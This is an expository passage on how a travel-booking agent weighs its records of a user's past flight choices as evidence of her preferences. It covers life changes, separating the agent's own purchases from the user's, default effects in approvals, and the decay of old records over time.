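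When the agent learns of a major change, such as a move, a divorce or a new job, it should suspend the records that the change affects and ask about the important ones. A new job might affect decisions about work travel and early meetings, but probably not about toothpaste. Some changes are temporary: a broken leg might justify a preference for nonstop flights for three months, after which the older bookings become useful again.

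Xiong and colleagues ran a similar test, sorting tasks into three groups and giving them to their agents one group at a time. The agents generally performed about as well as they had with the tasks mixed together. For the health-records agent, combining both deletion rules worked better than removing only records with poor results. But the test changed only the kind of task, and a person's preferences can change even when the task stays the same. A new parent, for example, may now choose differently between the same two flights.

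### Keeping the agent's choices separate

A purchase that the agent made alone should have a weight of 0 as evidence of what Mara would choose. The agent can then buy any number of one-stop flights without adding to the evidence that Mara would choose them. This requires a reliable record of who made each choice, because the airline's confirmation will have Mara's name on it whether she or the agent chose the flight.

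Purchases that Mara approved are harder to classify. If the agent shows her one flight and she taps "approve", she has accepted a default. That is weak evidence of what she prefers, much like an employee staying in a savings plan the company chose. If the agent shows her two flights in random order with no recommendation, her choice is much closer to one she made herself.

Rejecting a proposal usually reveals more about a user's preferences than accepting one. If the agent suggests a one-stop flight and Mara switches to the nonstop, she didn't choose it because it was the default. The agent should give that record a high weight, but check whether something unusual about the trip explains her choice. It should also save which options it showed her, because if it had hidden every nonstop above $400, her purchases would partly reflect that filter.

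The agent's own purchases can still provide evidence about results. If it books a one-stop flight and Mara says afterwards that she enjoyed the layover, that is a reason to consider another, even though she didn't choose the first one. The trip could count in full in the case-based formula, which scores options by their results, but it would not count in the vote.

If the agent makes every booking, however, Mara's own choices will keep getting older, with no new ones to replace them. With a half-life of two years, booking B would have only an eighth of its original weight after six years. The agent could prevent this by occasionally asking her to choose between two flights without recommending either, preferably when she has time to think.
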